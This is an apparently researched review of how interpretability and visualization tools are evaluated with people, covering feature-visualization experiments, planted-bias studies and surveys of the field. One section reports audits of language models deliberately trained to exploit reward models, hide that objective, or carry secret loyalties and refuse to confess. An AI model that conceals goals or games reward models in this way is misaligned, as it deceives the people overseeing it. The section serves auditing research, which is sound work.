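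In contests where Anthropic and others plant a flaw for auditors to find, the organisers can measure a method's benefit directly because they know what the flaw is. Nobody has the answer in advance in a real audit, but laboratories could still learn from these audits by keeping better records. For every problem they confirm, they could note which method first led them to suspect it, how many hours it took and how many other leads from that method led to no confirmed problem.

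## Experiments with a known right answer

Researchers can score what people conclude from a display if they know the right answer in advance, either because they computed it from the network or because they planted a flaw for people to find. Heulot and colleagues took this approach with projections when they tested ProxiViz. Most experiments on other displays test a single kind of picture or list outside any larger program, but they can still show whether people learn anything true from the parts of a tool, and whether they would learn as much from something simpler.

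### Guessing which image activates a unit

Summit and Activation Atlas rely on feature visualizations, on the assumption that people can tell from a synthetic image what a channel responds to. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on InceptionV1. For one channel at a time, participants saw nine reference images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The references were either synthetic images or photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the channel strongly, so guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

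The ten people in the first experiment were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic references and 92 percent with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The accuracy gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who were right 72 percent of the time with synthetic references and 91 percent with photographs. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones.

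Photographs may have an unfair advantage as explanations when the question is also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network responds to natural inputs. Summit puts the synthetic image in the graph and shows photographs only when the user points at a channel. Most of its users want to know about natural inputs, so the opposite arrangement would probably inform them better.

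The researchers made the task as easy as they could by taking the two new photographs from the extremes of the channel's activation range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers. People were right about 80 percent of the time when the references were photographs. Synthetic images were less helpful for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

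For two of the networks, the researchers then made the questions harder by using less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and came close to chance when they were synthetic images. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 percent of the dataset does. In a set of 50,000 photographs, 500 lie above that point, and a typical tool shows about ten of them. People therefore learn to recognise the most extreme cases from top-activating examples, but learn much less about how the unit behaves on other inputs.

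### Right answers without understanding

Even the easy scores overstate what people understood. If all the weakly activating references show corn, a participant can reject a new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the activation ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

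Correcting for each network's own baseline changes which one looks more interpretable. ResNet-50 originally scored higher, at 83 percent compared with 80 percent for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 gained more over its baseline, about 26 points compared with 23.

Elimination probably doesn't explain the advantage of photographs over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues left out the weakly activating references in some trials, and photographs still did better. When people saw only one strongly activating reference, they scored 73 percent if it was a photograph and about 65 percent if it was a synthetic image.

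### Covering part of a photograph

Defenders of feature visualization have a better argument, which the two-choice task cannot test. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not show which of the two activates a unit. A synthetic image should show this, because it contains only what raises the activation.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should reject the copy in which the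 eyes are covered.

Four groups of 50 online workers each saw one kind of reference: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. A fifth group of 50 saw no references. Accuracy was 67 percent with synthetic images, 66 to 67 percent with the other references, and 60 percent with none. The group without references probably did that well because people can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky.

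The references therefore added about seven points. Suppose that people who learn nothing from the references get 60 percent right and people who learn what they need get everything right. If k is the share of questions on which the references give people the answer, then

0.67 = k + (1 − k) × 0.60

which gives k = 0.175, or about one question in six. The synthetic images were no better than photographs at the one thing they were supposed to do better.

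### Newer visualizations and features

Those experiments used older ways of making synthetic images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) introduced a method that imitates the activations of real images instead of making the unit's activation as high as possible. It collects real images related to the unit, records how activations are distributed across each channel of several layers, and adjusts the synthetic image until its activations are distributed similarly. This discourages the repeated patterns that often fill older visualizations, because real images seldom activate a channel everywhere at once. For units inside the network, the method also gives more weight to the activations that contribute to the chosen unit.

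In one study, 58 volunteers described what a visualization of a class showed, without being told the class. A text encoder then measured how close each description was to the class name. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. This is better evidence than the study's ratings, since participants couldn't succeed just by finding the image attractive.

Another 42 people did a choice test based on the experiment with covered photographs. Across nine units in ResNet-50, they were right 95.2 percent of the time with VITAL, 88.9 percent with MACO (a 2023 method), and 87.3 percent with an older standard method. Each person saw one method per unit, so each method received about 126 answers, and VITAL's lead over MACO amounts to eight answers. The scores are much higher than the 67 percent of 2021, but the network and units were different, so the comparison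 doesn't show how much the visualizations have improved.

Görgün and colleagues do not report a group that saw photographs instead of synthetic images, although photographs had done at least as well in every earlier experiment. The comparison would have been easy because anyone who runs VITAL already has the photographs. To visualize a unit inside the network, the method starts from 50 image patches that activate the unit strongly. Generating the synthetic image then takes another two to three minutes of computing per unit, which is worthwhile only if the image adds something to the photographs.

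Colin and colleagues developed two tests in which participants could not find the answer by eliminating wrong options, and applied them to sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Participants saw a synthetic image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it is active. They then either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers 13,400 answers from 377 people.

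To score a click, the researchers compare the activation at that spot with the rest of the new photograph's heatmap. If p is the share of pixels with lower values and m is the same share for the average value, the score is

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

With m = 0.6, a click on a spot that is more active than 90 percent of the image scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875. A score of 0.5 means that the spot has average activation. When m = 0.6, random clicking would score slightly less than this, 0.45 on average.

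The median score was 86 out of 100 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of the same size: DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. So people can learn something true about SAE features from a page of examples, though less about features of the models developers now use most. Because participants saw the synthetic image, photographs and heatmaps together, it is unclear which of these helped.

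People who described features were slightly more confident about DINOv2 than about any other model, averaging 3.68 out of 5. But DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks, and different people's descriptions of the same DINOv2 feature agreed least. A study based only on confidence ratings could have ranked DINOv2 first.

### Rebuilding a target with sliders

The experiments described so far show people a fixed set of images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed a test in which participants change the representation and see the result. It uses generative models, which turn a short list of numbers into an image or a curve. Participants have one slider for each number and must adjust the sliders until the model's output matches a target. The program continuously shows how closely the two match and records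 each slider movement.

For black-and-white images, the mismatch is roughly the share of active pixels that differ. If 200 pixels are white in at least one of the two images and 20 of those are white in only one, the mismatch is 20/200 = 0.1, which is just close enough to pass. Participants could give up on a target after 30 seconds.

The researchers knew in advance which models people should find easy. In one model, each slider controls a single property, such as the size, rotation or horizontal position of a shape. A plain autoencoder, which learns a compressed code for the same images, mixes these properties. A variational autoencoder, whose training favours a more orderly code, falls between the two. Fifteen online workers tried all three models on images of shapes, and another fifteen tried three similar models on curves.

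| Model | Targets matched, shapes | Targets matched, curves |
|---|---|---|
| One property per slider | 75% | 83% |
| Variational autoencoder | 51% | 63% |
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% |

The researchers compared this with a simpler quiz, in which people looked at example images and judged whether one hidden number was low, medium or high. The quiz didn't reliably distinguish the models. On the curves, people were right 81 percent of the time with the plain autoencoder but only 65 percent with the model that has one property per slider, the reverse of what a measure of understanding should show.

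Recordings of people thinking aloud help explain this. Some compared the test image with the examples by eye without trying to work out what the number meant. This was often easy with the plain autoencoder, because its examples for "low" and "high" varied so little. In the better model, a shape rotated by almost 360 degrees looks the same as one that is hardly rotated, so "high" and "low" were impossible to tell apart. Feature browsers use top-activating examples in much the same way, so a user may be able to match new passages to them without understanding the feature.

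The slider task is harder to pass by matching, but people can still move the sliders by trial and error while watching the agreement score. One participant did this with the plain autoencoder after failing to understand its sliders. The task also needs a model that turns the representation back into something people can see, and the number of sliders has to be small. The models for shapes and curves had five sliders, whereas one layer of Gemma-2-2b has 2,304 numbers for each token.

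### Looking for planted biases

Developers usually want to know what a classifier relies on, not what one unit responds to. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can find this out. They created Two4Two, which generates images of two invented animals, each made of eight blocks. The "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, and the "Stretchy" has it moved outwards. The generator also controls the animal's colour, block roundness and posture, as well as the background.

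The researchers planted two biases. When the legs were in an ambiguous position, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped a classifier decide. Stretchies with clearly positioned legs tended to have rounder blocks, but shape gave no extra help in the ambiguous cases. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

A classifier may ignore a bias in its training data, so the researchers also measured what their classifier had learned. They generated pairs of images that differed in only one attribute and counted how often the predicted class changed. For the same pairs, they calculated R², the share of variation in the classifier's output change that a linear fit to the attribute change explains. An attribute with an R² near zero may change some predictions, but not in a consistent direction.

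The 240 participants in the main study were lay people with academic degrees. After three short training videos, they saw one of three displays and judged whether each attribute was relevant to the classifier:

- *The grid* showed 50 images in five columns, from those the classifier was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies.
- *The counterfactuals* showed how an image would have to change for the classifier to change its mind.
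- *The concepts* were directions that an algorithm had found in the activations of a middle layer. For each one, the display showed five example images with the corresponding regions highlighted.

The counterfactuals come from a classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into a vector z and computes the score w·z + b. Adding αw to z changes the score by α‖w‖². For example, if w = (1, 2) and α = 0.5, the score rises by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Running the classifier backwards then turns the new vector into the counterfactual image.

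The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers showed that they had misunderstood or copied text. The table gives the two measures of each attribute's influence, then the percentage of the remaining 192 people who judged it correctly.

| Attribute | Predictions changed | R² | Right answer | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 | Relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
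| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 | Relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 | Relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 | Irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.00 | Irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | | | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The grid needs only images and the classifier's outputs, but it did far better than the concepts and about as well as the counterfactuals. People who saw the concepts would have scored 68 percent if they had reversed all their answers, so the display had misled them. Many expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted on its own, but colour, shape and legs are all in the same part of the image, and the highlighting often covered the whole animal. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the classifier's output (0.21 to 0.34). As with Summit's channels, an algorithm had found patterns in the activations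 that were not necessarily important for the decision.

The counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which they often missed with the grid. But the counterfactuals also changed the background slightly, less than a tenth as much as they changed the legs. Of the 21 people who mentioned this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. The display was accurate, since the classifier's output does depend a little on the background, but people could not judge which changes were too small to matter.

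The right answers depend on how relevance is measured. Changing the block shape altered 3.9 percent of predictions and bending the animal altered 3.6 percent, so the two are clearly separated into relevant and irrelevant only when measured by R². The displays were also static, so it is unclear whether people would have corrected a misleading first impression if they could have searched, filtered or tested their own images. Experts might also have interpreted the concepts more cautiously than lay people did.

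### Why the baseline matters

Comparing a display with random guessing can show that it contains some information, but not that anyone needs the display to get it. The results here are less impressive when compared with simpler alternatives. Most of the 84.5 percent accuracy with counterfactuals was also available from a grid of images sorted by the classifier's output. Similarly, people scored 82 percent with synthetic images but 92 percent with photographs, and the 67 percent result was only 7 points above what people scored without any references.

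A fair comparison also requires a well-designed baseline. Sixt and colleagues redesigned their baseline grid several times and showed the same number of images in each condition. A poor baseline could have made the counterfactuals look like a clear improvement. The Embedding Comparator may have had this advantage, since it was compared with a notebook that didn't rank words.

There are two good reasons to keep a tool that only ties with its baseline. First, two methods with the same average can have different strengths. A developer who worries about subtle biases might accept the counterfactuals' false alarms about the background to find more problems like colour. Second, simple methods can stop working at larger scales. Fifty images are enough to get an idea of a classifier of invented animals, but someone investigating a language model has to guess which of countless possible prompts to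 try, so audits of language models are a more favourable test for feature search.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of human auditors who did not know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. This is good evidence that such access helps, but it does not show how much searching the sparse autoencoders' features contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data.

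In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them repeat each audit many times and assess each tool separately. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The training data was either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess, which produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

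The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. Each model was audited 16 times with each tool, for 896 audits per tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tools needed no access to the model's activations. A second language model wrote many varied prompts, the tool ran them all, and the agent read the results. The success rate was 58.0 percent when the prompts were raw text for the model to continue, 53.2 percent when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6 percent when the tool supplied the opening words of the model's answer. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, so the number and variety of prompts probably explain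 the improvement.

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit for any type of model. Other tools that read or change activations helped with some of the easier targets. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9 percent across five such tools, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. These tools made almost no difference on models trained with example conversations. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3 percent.

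The autoencoder tool in this test was much more limited than a feature browser. It ran 50 general prompts through the model, listed the most active features at each token and removed positions where the features seemed to have nothing in common. A feature connected with a secret loyalty might not be active on any of those prompts. The agent also could not look the feature up by name, as a Neuronpedia user who suspected such a loyalty could. The result is therefore strong evidence against giving an agent a general list of features, but weaker evidence against targeted search by a person.

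Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good evidence did not always lead the agent to a correct guess. Some tools produced accurate clues when tested separately, but the agent used those tools too little, could not pick out the useful clues, or failed to turn them into a hypothesis. Human users may have the same trouble getting from a finding to an insight, and a clearer display would help with only some of it.

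One tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from an automatic testing program called Petri. With this tool, the agent's overall success rate was 30.9 percent, slightly lower than with chat alone, but the results again varied with the kind of model being audited. The agent recognised models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 audits with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37. An auditor with enough time should therefore use both chat and the summaries.

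Newer ways of reading activations do better than feature lists, though their advantage over simple prompts is less clear. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so an auditor can ask it directly what the other model is hiding. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports three tests in which a model keeps a secret. The oracles beat every other interpretability method on all three. On two, they also matched or beat the best method that works without access to activations, which is to have the model finish a user's message that begins with words such as "The secret is".

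### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours are imperfect tests because narrow extra training may leave unusually clear traces in the activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for right answers about behaviour that arose without being planted. Their program, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and has an AI agent pick out surprising responses. The agent then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

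In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code with a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only one of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

For each edit, the question is whether the change would alter the behaviour, and the answer is known. The researchers count the answer as yes if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as no if it moved by 15 or less, and they exclude the cases in between. The "no" cases are not obvious, because they are hypotheses that the investigating agent chose to test.

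Claude Opus 4.8 then answered these questions from the transcript alone, or with up to five uses of one tool. The tools were an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, and a sparse autoencoder that listed the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with automatic explanations. None of them improved its predictions for Gemma-3-27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools either. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions and settings for each tool also did not help.

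The tools influenced the predictions. Sometimes they revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorised, but about as often they missed the cause or pointed to a wrong one. Their output usually included both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever explained how the two were connected. When the edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the cause explicitly in only 0.6 percent of cases. Feature pages and activation maps have the same limitation.

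The finding limits what we can conclude from the successes of natural language autoencoders on deliberately misaligned models. A tool may help an auditor notice a model's hidden goal but be of little use for explaining an ordinary mistake. Karvonen and colleagues did not test people, who have less practice than Claude Opus 4.8 at reading long transcripts and might gain more from a summary.

They also excluded steering and other interventions, because a predictor that could change the model would almost be running the experiment itself. A developer has no reason to accept that restriction. Anyone who can read a model's activations can usually also edit the prompt and rerun the model, and a complete investigation with 5 to 15 such edits cost about one to two dollars.

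## Reviews of how these tools are evaluated

Several groups of researchers have each read dozens of papers and recorded how the papers support their claims, because an evaluation of one tool can't show which evaluation methods are typical of the field. Subramonyam and Hullman, who did this in the most detail, wanted to know whether visualization for machine learning helps people improve models, as the papers often claim.

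### From insight to measured improvement

The review started with 414 papers published between 2010 and 2022. To qualify, a paper had to present an interactive visualization, explain how using it could change a model or its development, state design goals and include some kind of evaluation. Seventy-six papers met these criteria. Two researchers analysed 52 of them, spending two to three hours on each.

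For each insight a paper described, the reviewers recorded what the user concluded, what the user needed to know beforehand, and which dataset and model were involved. They also noted any algorithm, such as t-SNE, that had transformed the data before the user saw it. They recorded any action that followed, and whether someone had carried it out or only proposed it.

One of their examples is CNNVis, a 2016 tool for examining convolutional networks. An expert using it concluded that neurons in the lower layers detect simple features such as corners. For a concrete action, they cite an expert who added batch normalization (a step that rescales activations during training) and retrained the network, which lowered its error by 9 percent.

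In 27 of the 52 papers, someone acted on an insight, but in 12 of these only the paper's own authors did. Another 15 papers proposed an action that nobody took, and ten mentioned no action. Only 19 papers described or measured how an action affected the model or its development. Even these 19 don't show that the tool was necessary, because a before-and-after comparison can't show what the expert would have done without it. For example, batch normalization was already well known in 2016, so an expert might have tried it anyway.

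All 52 papers included a case study or a usage scenario, and 34 also collected users' opinions. Only eight measured users' performance, for example by timing them or scoring their answers. Many papers accepted experts' insights without checking them. Among the exceptions, Perturber, a tool for studying the robustness of image classifiers, tested whether users' insights also held for other images or networks. TopoAct, which displays the shape of a network's activations, used PCA to check structures found with another method.

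The experts were often involved in the project. In forty papers, experts helped decide what the tool should do, usually two to 20 per paper, and several teams later asked the same experts to evaluate the result. In three papers, the authors served as the experts. The CNNVis team met regularly with six deep learning experts for a year, and three of them became co-authors. Such people know the tool's purpose and probably share its designers' assumptions, so their success is weak evidence of how well a stranger would do.

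Twenty of the tools were for convolutional networks and eight for recurrent ones, which process sequences step by step. The same datasets also recur. Nine papers used ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and six used MNIST. Familiar data make an insight easier to check, but they also allow designers to build a tool around patterns already known to them. Subramonyam and Hullman note that one successful example proves only that a tool can help. Showing that it helps on average would require many cases and a comparison with what experts do without it.

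### What the count covers

Subramonyam and Hullman's sample covers much more than tools for displaying internal representations. It also includes programs for building decision trees, choosing input variables and correcting mislabelled training data. The tools that display internal representations include ActiVis, Summit, NeuroCartography, ConceptExplainer, CNNVis, TopoAct, DeepEyes and two tools for recurrent networks, LSTMVis and RNNVis. The percentages describe the whole sample, so they might be different for this group. Subramonyam and Hullman left out the Embedding Projector because people can also use it for purposes other than machine learning.

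The reviewers recorded the insights that papers reported but did not test them. For instance, they list a Summit example in which an analyst verifies that the network distinguishes black bears from brown bears by colour, but Hohman and colleagues, who built Summit, had only inferred this from the graph. A count of reported insights can therefore include false ones.

Both researchers coded the first five papers, but only one of them coded each of the rest, so some classifications might change with a second reader. The main result is unlikely to depend on which papers they included. Even if all 24 qualifying papers they left out had reported an effect on the model, the share reporting one would be 43 out of 76, or 57 percent. Their criteria probably make the field look better than it is, because they excluded papers with no evaluation.

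### A narrower survey of deep learning tools

La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, covered tools closer to those discussed here. They collected 196 papers and kept 67 whose tools help explain a deep network's behaviour. At least two team members read each paper. Their review, too, left out embedding tools, partly because many embeddings do not come from deep networks. Summit, NeuroCartography, ActiVis and LSTMVis appear in both reviews, so the two samples are not independent.

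Twenty-four of the 67 papers offered only a usage scenario, in which the authors work through an example themselves. Just five, including NeuroCartography, ran a quantitative user study. This is a smaller share than the eight of 52 papers in the other review that measured users' performance, although the two reviews define their categories differently.

La Rosa and colleagues also examined what users could do with each tool. In 37 of the 67, users could explore the results but not change the input or the model. Another 20 let them change the input, and ten let them change something inside the model, such as an activation. Only six tools supported verifying hypotheses as well as exploration. With most of these tools, a user who noticed a pattern had to leave the program to test it. Newer tools for language models offer more support for testing. Neuronpedia and ConceptViz both let users enter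 their own sentences and steer the model.

Outsiders could try only a minority of the tools. Forty-two papers came with neither code nor a demonstration, and 23 came with code. Three members of the team judged that 19 of the 23 programs, or 28 percent of all the tools, were easy to run and gave results that were easy to reproduce. Summit and NeuroCartography are among the tools with both public code and a demonstration.

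Despite these figures, La Rosa and colleagues call the advantages of such systems "undeniable" and consider the evaluations in line with good practice in visual analytics, though they recommend involving more users. Subramonyam and Hullman are more critical because they judge the evidence against the papers' claims rather than against customary practice. Their standard is better for judging insights about a network. If an author's own walkthrough counts as an evaluation in a field, a paper can follow good practice without anyone checking whether the insight is true.

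### Reviews that include language models

The more recent reviews cover language models but have a different focus. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, summarised nearly 70 works on interpreting language models to make them safer, including visual tools for neurons and activation vectors. Their overview table lists the safety problem, the method and the type of tool, but not how the tools were tested. They say that evaluating interpretations and presenting them in ways that suit the user are open problems.

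Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, classified interfaces by how people interact with a model's internals, which part they access, what that part represents and what the interface is for. They found that most interfaces serve expert auditors and few serve lay users. Three years earlier, La Rosa and colleagues had found a similar imbalance, with only ten of the 67 tools they reviewed meant for people with little or no knowledge of deep learning. Neither of these newer classifications covers how often anyone measured an improvement, so we can't tell from them whether Subramonyam and Hullman's result also holds for language-model tools.

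A much broader count suggests that visualization researchers involve people more often than others who work on explaining AI. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 253 that mentioned user studies or similar terms. Of these, 128 included a human evaluation, which is 0.7 percent of the total. The search may have missed studies described in other words, and many explanation methods never reach users directly. Still, the share is far lower than in visualization, where about two-thirds of the papers that Subramonyam and Hullman reviewed collected users' opinions, although the field lacks studies that score users' conclusions.

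### The field's defence

*In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) collected researchers' replies to complaints of this kind. Wu, Deng and colleagues first asked 24 researchers, first authors of 47 papers between them, what criticisms they had received from peer reviewers. They grouped the 257 answers into 36 criticisms and asked 17 researchers how to respond. The interviews covered visual analytics in general, including tools for sport, medicine and city planning.

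Seven of the criticisms are about evaluation. The table lists the main replies, with an assessment of whether they address the worry that nobody has checked the insights.

| Criticism | Main replies | Do they answer the worry? |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation is incomplete | Combine several methods that suit the paper's claims | Only if one of the methods tests the insights |
| The methods are unclear | Report the participants, the procedure and how the researchers analysed the data | Indirectly, because readers can then judge the study |
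| The users or data are unrealistic | Test with real experts and data, ideally over a long period | No, because experts can also be wrong at their own desks |
| There is no baseline | Fair baselines and standard tasks are hard to find, but researchers could remove parts of the system or use an early prototype | Yes, if they score users' conclusions |
| There are no quantitative results | Case studies aim for realism, and researchers can add questionnaires, logs or eye tracking | No, because these record opinions and behaviour |
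| The insights are doubtful or not new | Ask domain experts to assess them and show how they advance the subject | Partly |
| The meaning of expert feedback is unclear | Analyse it systematically instead of selecting praise | No |

Other criticisms concern the systems' purpose and design. When reviewers ask why a person needs to look at the data at all, the interviewees advise authors to show that automatic methods cannot solve the problem, not just that nobody has built a visual tool for it before. This has become harder because AI agents can now run audits and test many prompts without a display.

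Some interviewees thought that complicated problems need complicated displays, but more worried that users would find such systems too hard to learn. Several also wanted reviewers to care less about novel designs, arguing that a system is meant to solve a problem. Systems are criticized for rarely working outside the case they were built for, but one interviewee replied that "generalizability is not their goals".

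That last reply is reasonable for a tool built for one hospital or one factory. Subramonyam and Hullman likewise accept that a project can be valuable as an exploration, provided the researchers don't draw general conclusions from it. But even an insight about a single network can be false, so it needs to be tested on that network.

Expert judgement, the usual reply to doubts about insights, is also less useful for neural networks than in many other fields. A doctor can compare a pattern on the screen with a patient's history, but a machine learning researcher may have no independent record of what a channel or feature does, and often uses the tool for that reason. Researchers can, however, change the input or the network and see what happens. For example, they can train a network with a known bias and see whether users find it, as Sixt and colleagues did, so the shortage of standard tasks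 is a weaker excuse here.

Wu and colleagues mention experiments on the quality of insights as a more rigorous option. But they cite NeuroCartography as the example, and its experiment tested the groups the program produced rather than users' conclusions about the network.

The suggestion to remove parts of a system is more promising. Testing ConceptViz without its layer ranking, for instance, would show whether users need the ranking to find good features. Few researchers run such comparisons. Wu and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from a major visualization conference in 2021 and found three with a controlled comparison against a baseline. The 22 papers that observed people using a system averaged 4.7 participants.

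The replies generally explain why good evaluations are difficult more than they defend the weak ones. Ten interviewees called evaluation a grand challenge for the field, and two said that "usage scenarios are not evaluation". All the interviewees build such systems themselves, and many were recruited through personal or professional contacts, so any bias would probably be towards leniency.

### Proposals for reporting

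Subramonyam and Hullman ask researchers to report seven things:

1. all the datasets used in examples and evaluations
2. limits on scale and memory
3. how long users need to learn the system
4. what confused users and where they failed
5. statistics on the model and its use before and after any change the tool inspired
6. the settings of any algorithm that processes the data, and how the researchers chose them
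7. how much time and effort the researchers spent finding the insights they present

Most of this takes little effort to report, since a team already has the information. The last item would be especially useful for demonstrations. A new user can expect to find something soon if the designers found three surprises in five graphs, but not if they had to open 500. Of the 52 papers, Subramonyam and Hullman found only one, on LSTMVis, that explicitly mentioned searching widely before choosing an example. They present the whole list as tentative, because nobody has tested whether such reporting improves research.

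Newer papers vary in how closely they follow these proposals. Ren and colleagues measured how many points Embedding Atlas can draw. Kim and colleagues reported the length of DECODE's tutorial and described features that one expert had misjudged. Patel and colleagues came close to following the last proposal by reporting how many graphs they had annotated and read to find two good examples. Jeon and colleagues' review of projections showed that settings are still a weak point.

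Before-and-after figures are also uncommon. Arora and colleagues reported them for harmful medical advice, but to test their labels rather than to repair the model. The studies of ConceptViz and DECODE ended once users had found or sorted features, so they can't show whether doing so would lead to a better model or sparse autoencoder.

### Testing with outsiders

La Rosa and colleagues propose shared benchmarks with fixed data and tasks, so that researchers can compare tools directly. They also want more deep learning experts and end users to take part in tests. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found too little testing with target users. They ask researchers to report participants' expertise in the subject, in AI and in data analysis. The distinction matters for feature browsers because a chemist might recognise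 what the passages for a chemistry feature have in common but misread the t-SNE map, while an interpretability researcher might do the opposite.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends three tasks for testing explanations with people:

- **Prediction.** People see an explanation and predict what the model will do on new inputs. The researchers compare their accuracy with that of people who had no explanation.
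- **Identification.** People see a model's errors and look for the cause, with or without the explanation.
- **Agreement.** Several people explain the same thing independently, for instance by summarising the passages that activate a feature, and the researchers compare the results.

Prediction and identification come closest to testing insights, because researchers can score the answers against the model's behaviour. Agreement is weaker evidence, since people can make the same mistake. According to the review, studies with people are also expensive, and an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but not to experts in other fields, or the reverse.

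Some recent studies use stronger designs. *PatchLens* (2026) describes an interface that teaches non-experts how language models generate text. Its developers randomly assigned participants to either a guided tutorial in PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a widely used teaching tool, then tested their knowledge. Participants also rated their own understanding of the same topics, so the researchers could see who was overconfident. After the study, they compared the test questions with the content of both tools and found one question that relied on vocabulary specific to a single tool. Designers of research tools could use most of this design, though they would need questions about a particular network instead of language models in general.

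Outsiders can also check the research itself. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) had human judges and AI agents assess interpretability projects using the same checklists, which included rerunning the code and testing whether the findings generalised. The human judges needed an average of 2.2 hours per task, and often more than 3.35 hours for projects written by people. The agents caught problems that people had overlooked, but the human experts found 20 that the agents had missed. The agents and experts also disagreed about what counts as generalising. An agent might accept a finding after checking that the early layers of another model play the same role, which the experts considered insufficient.
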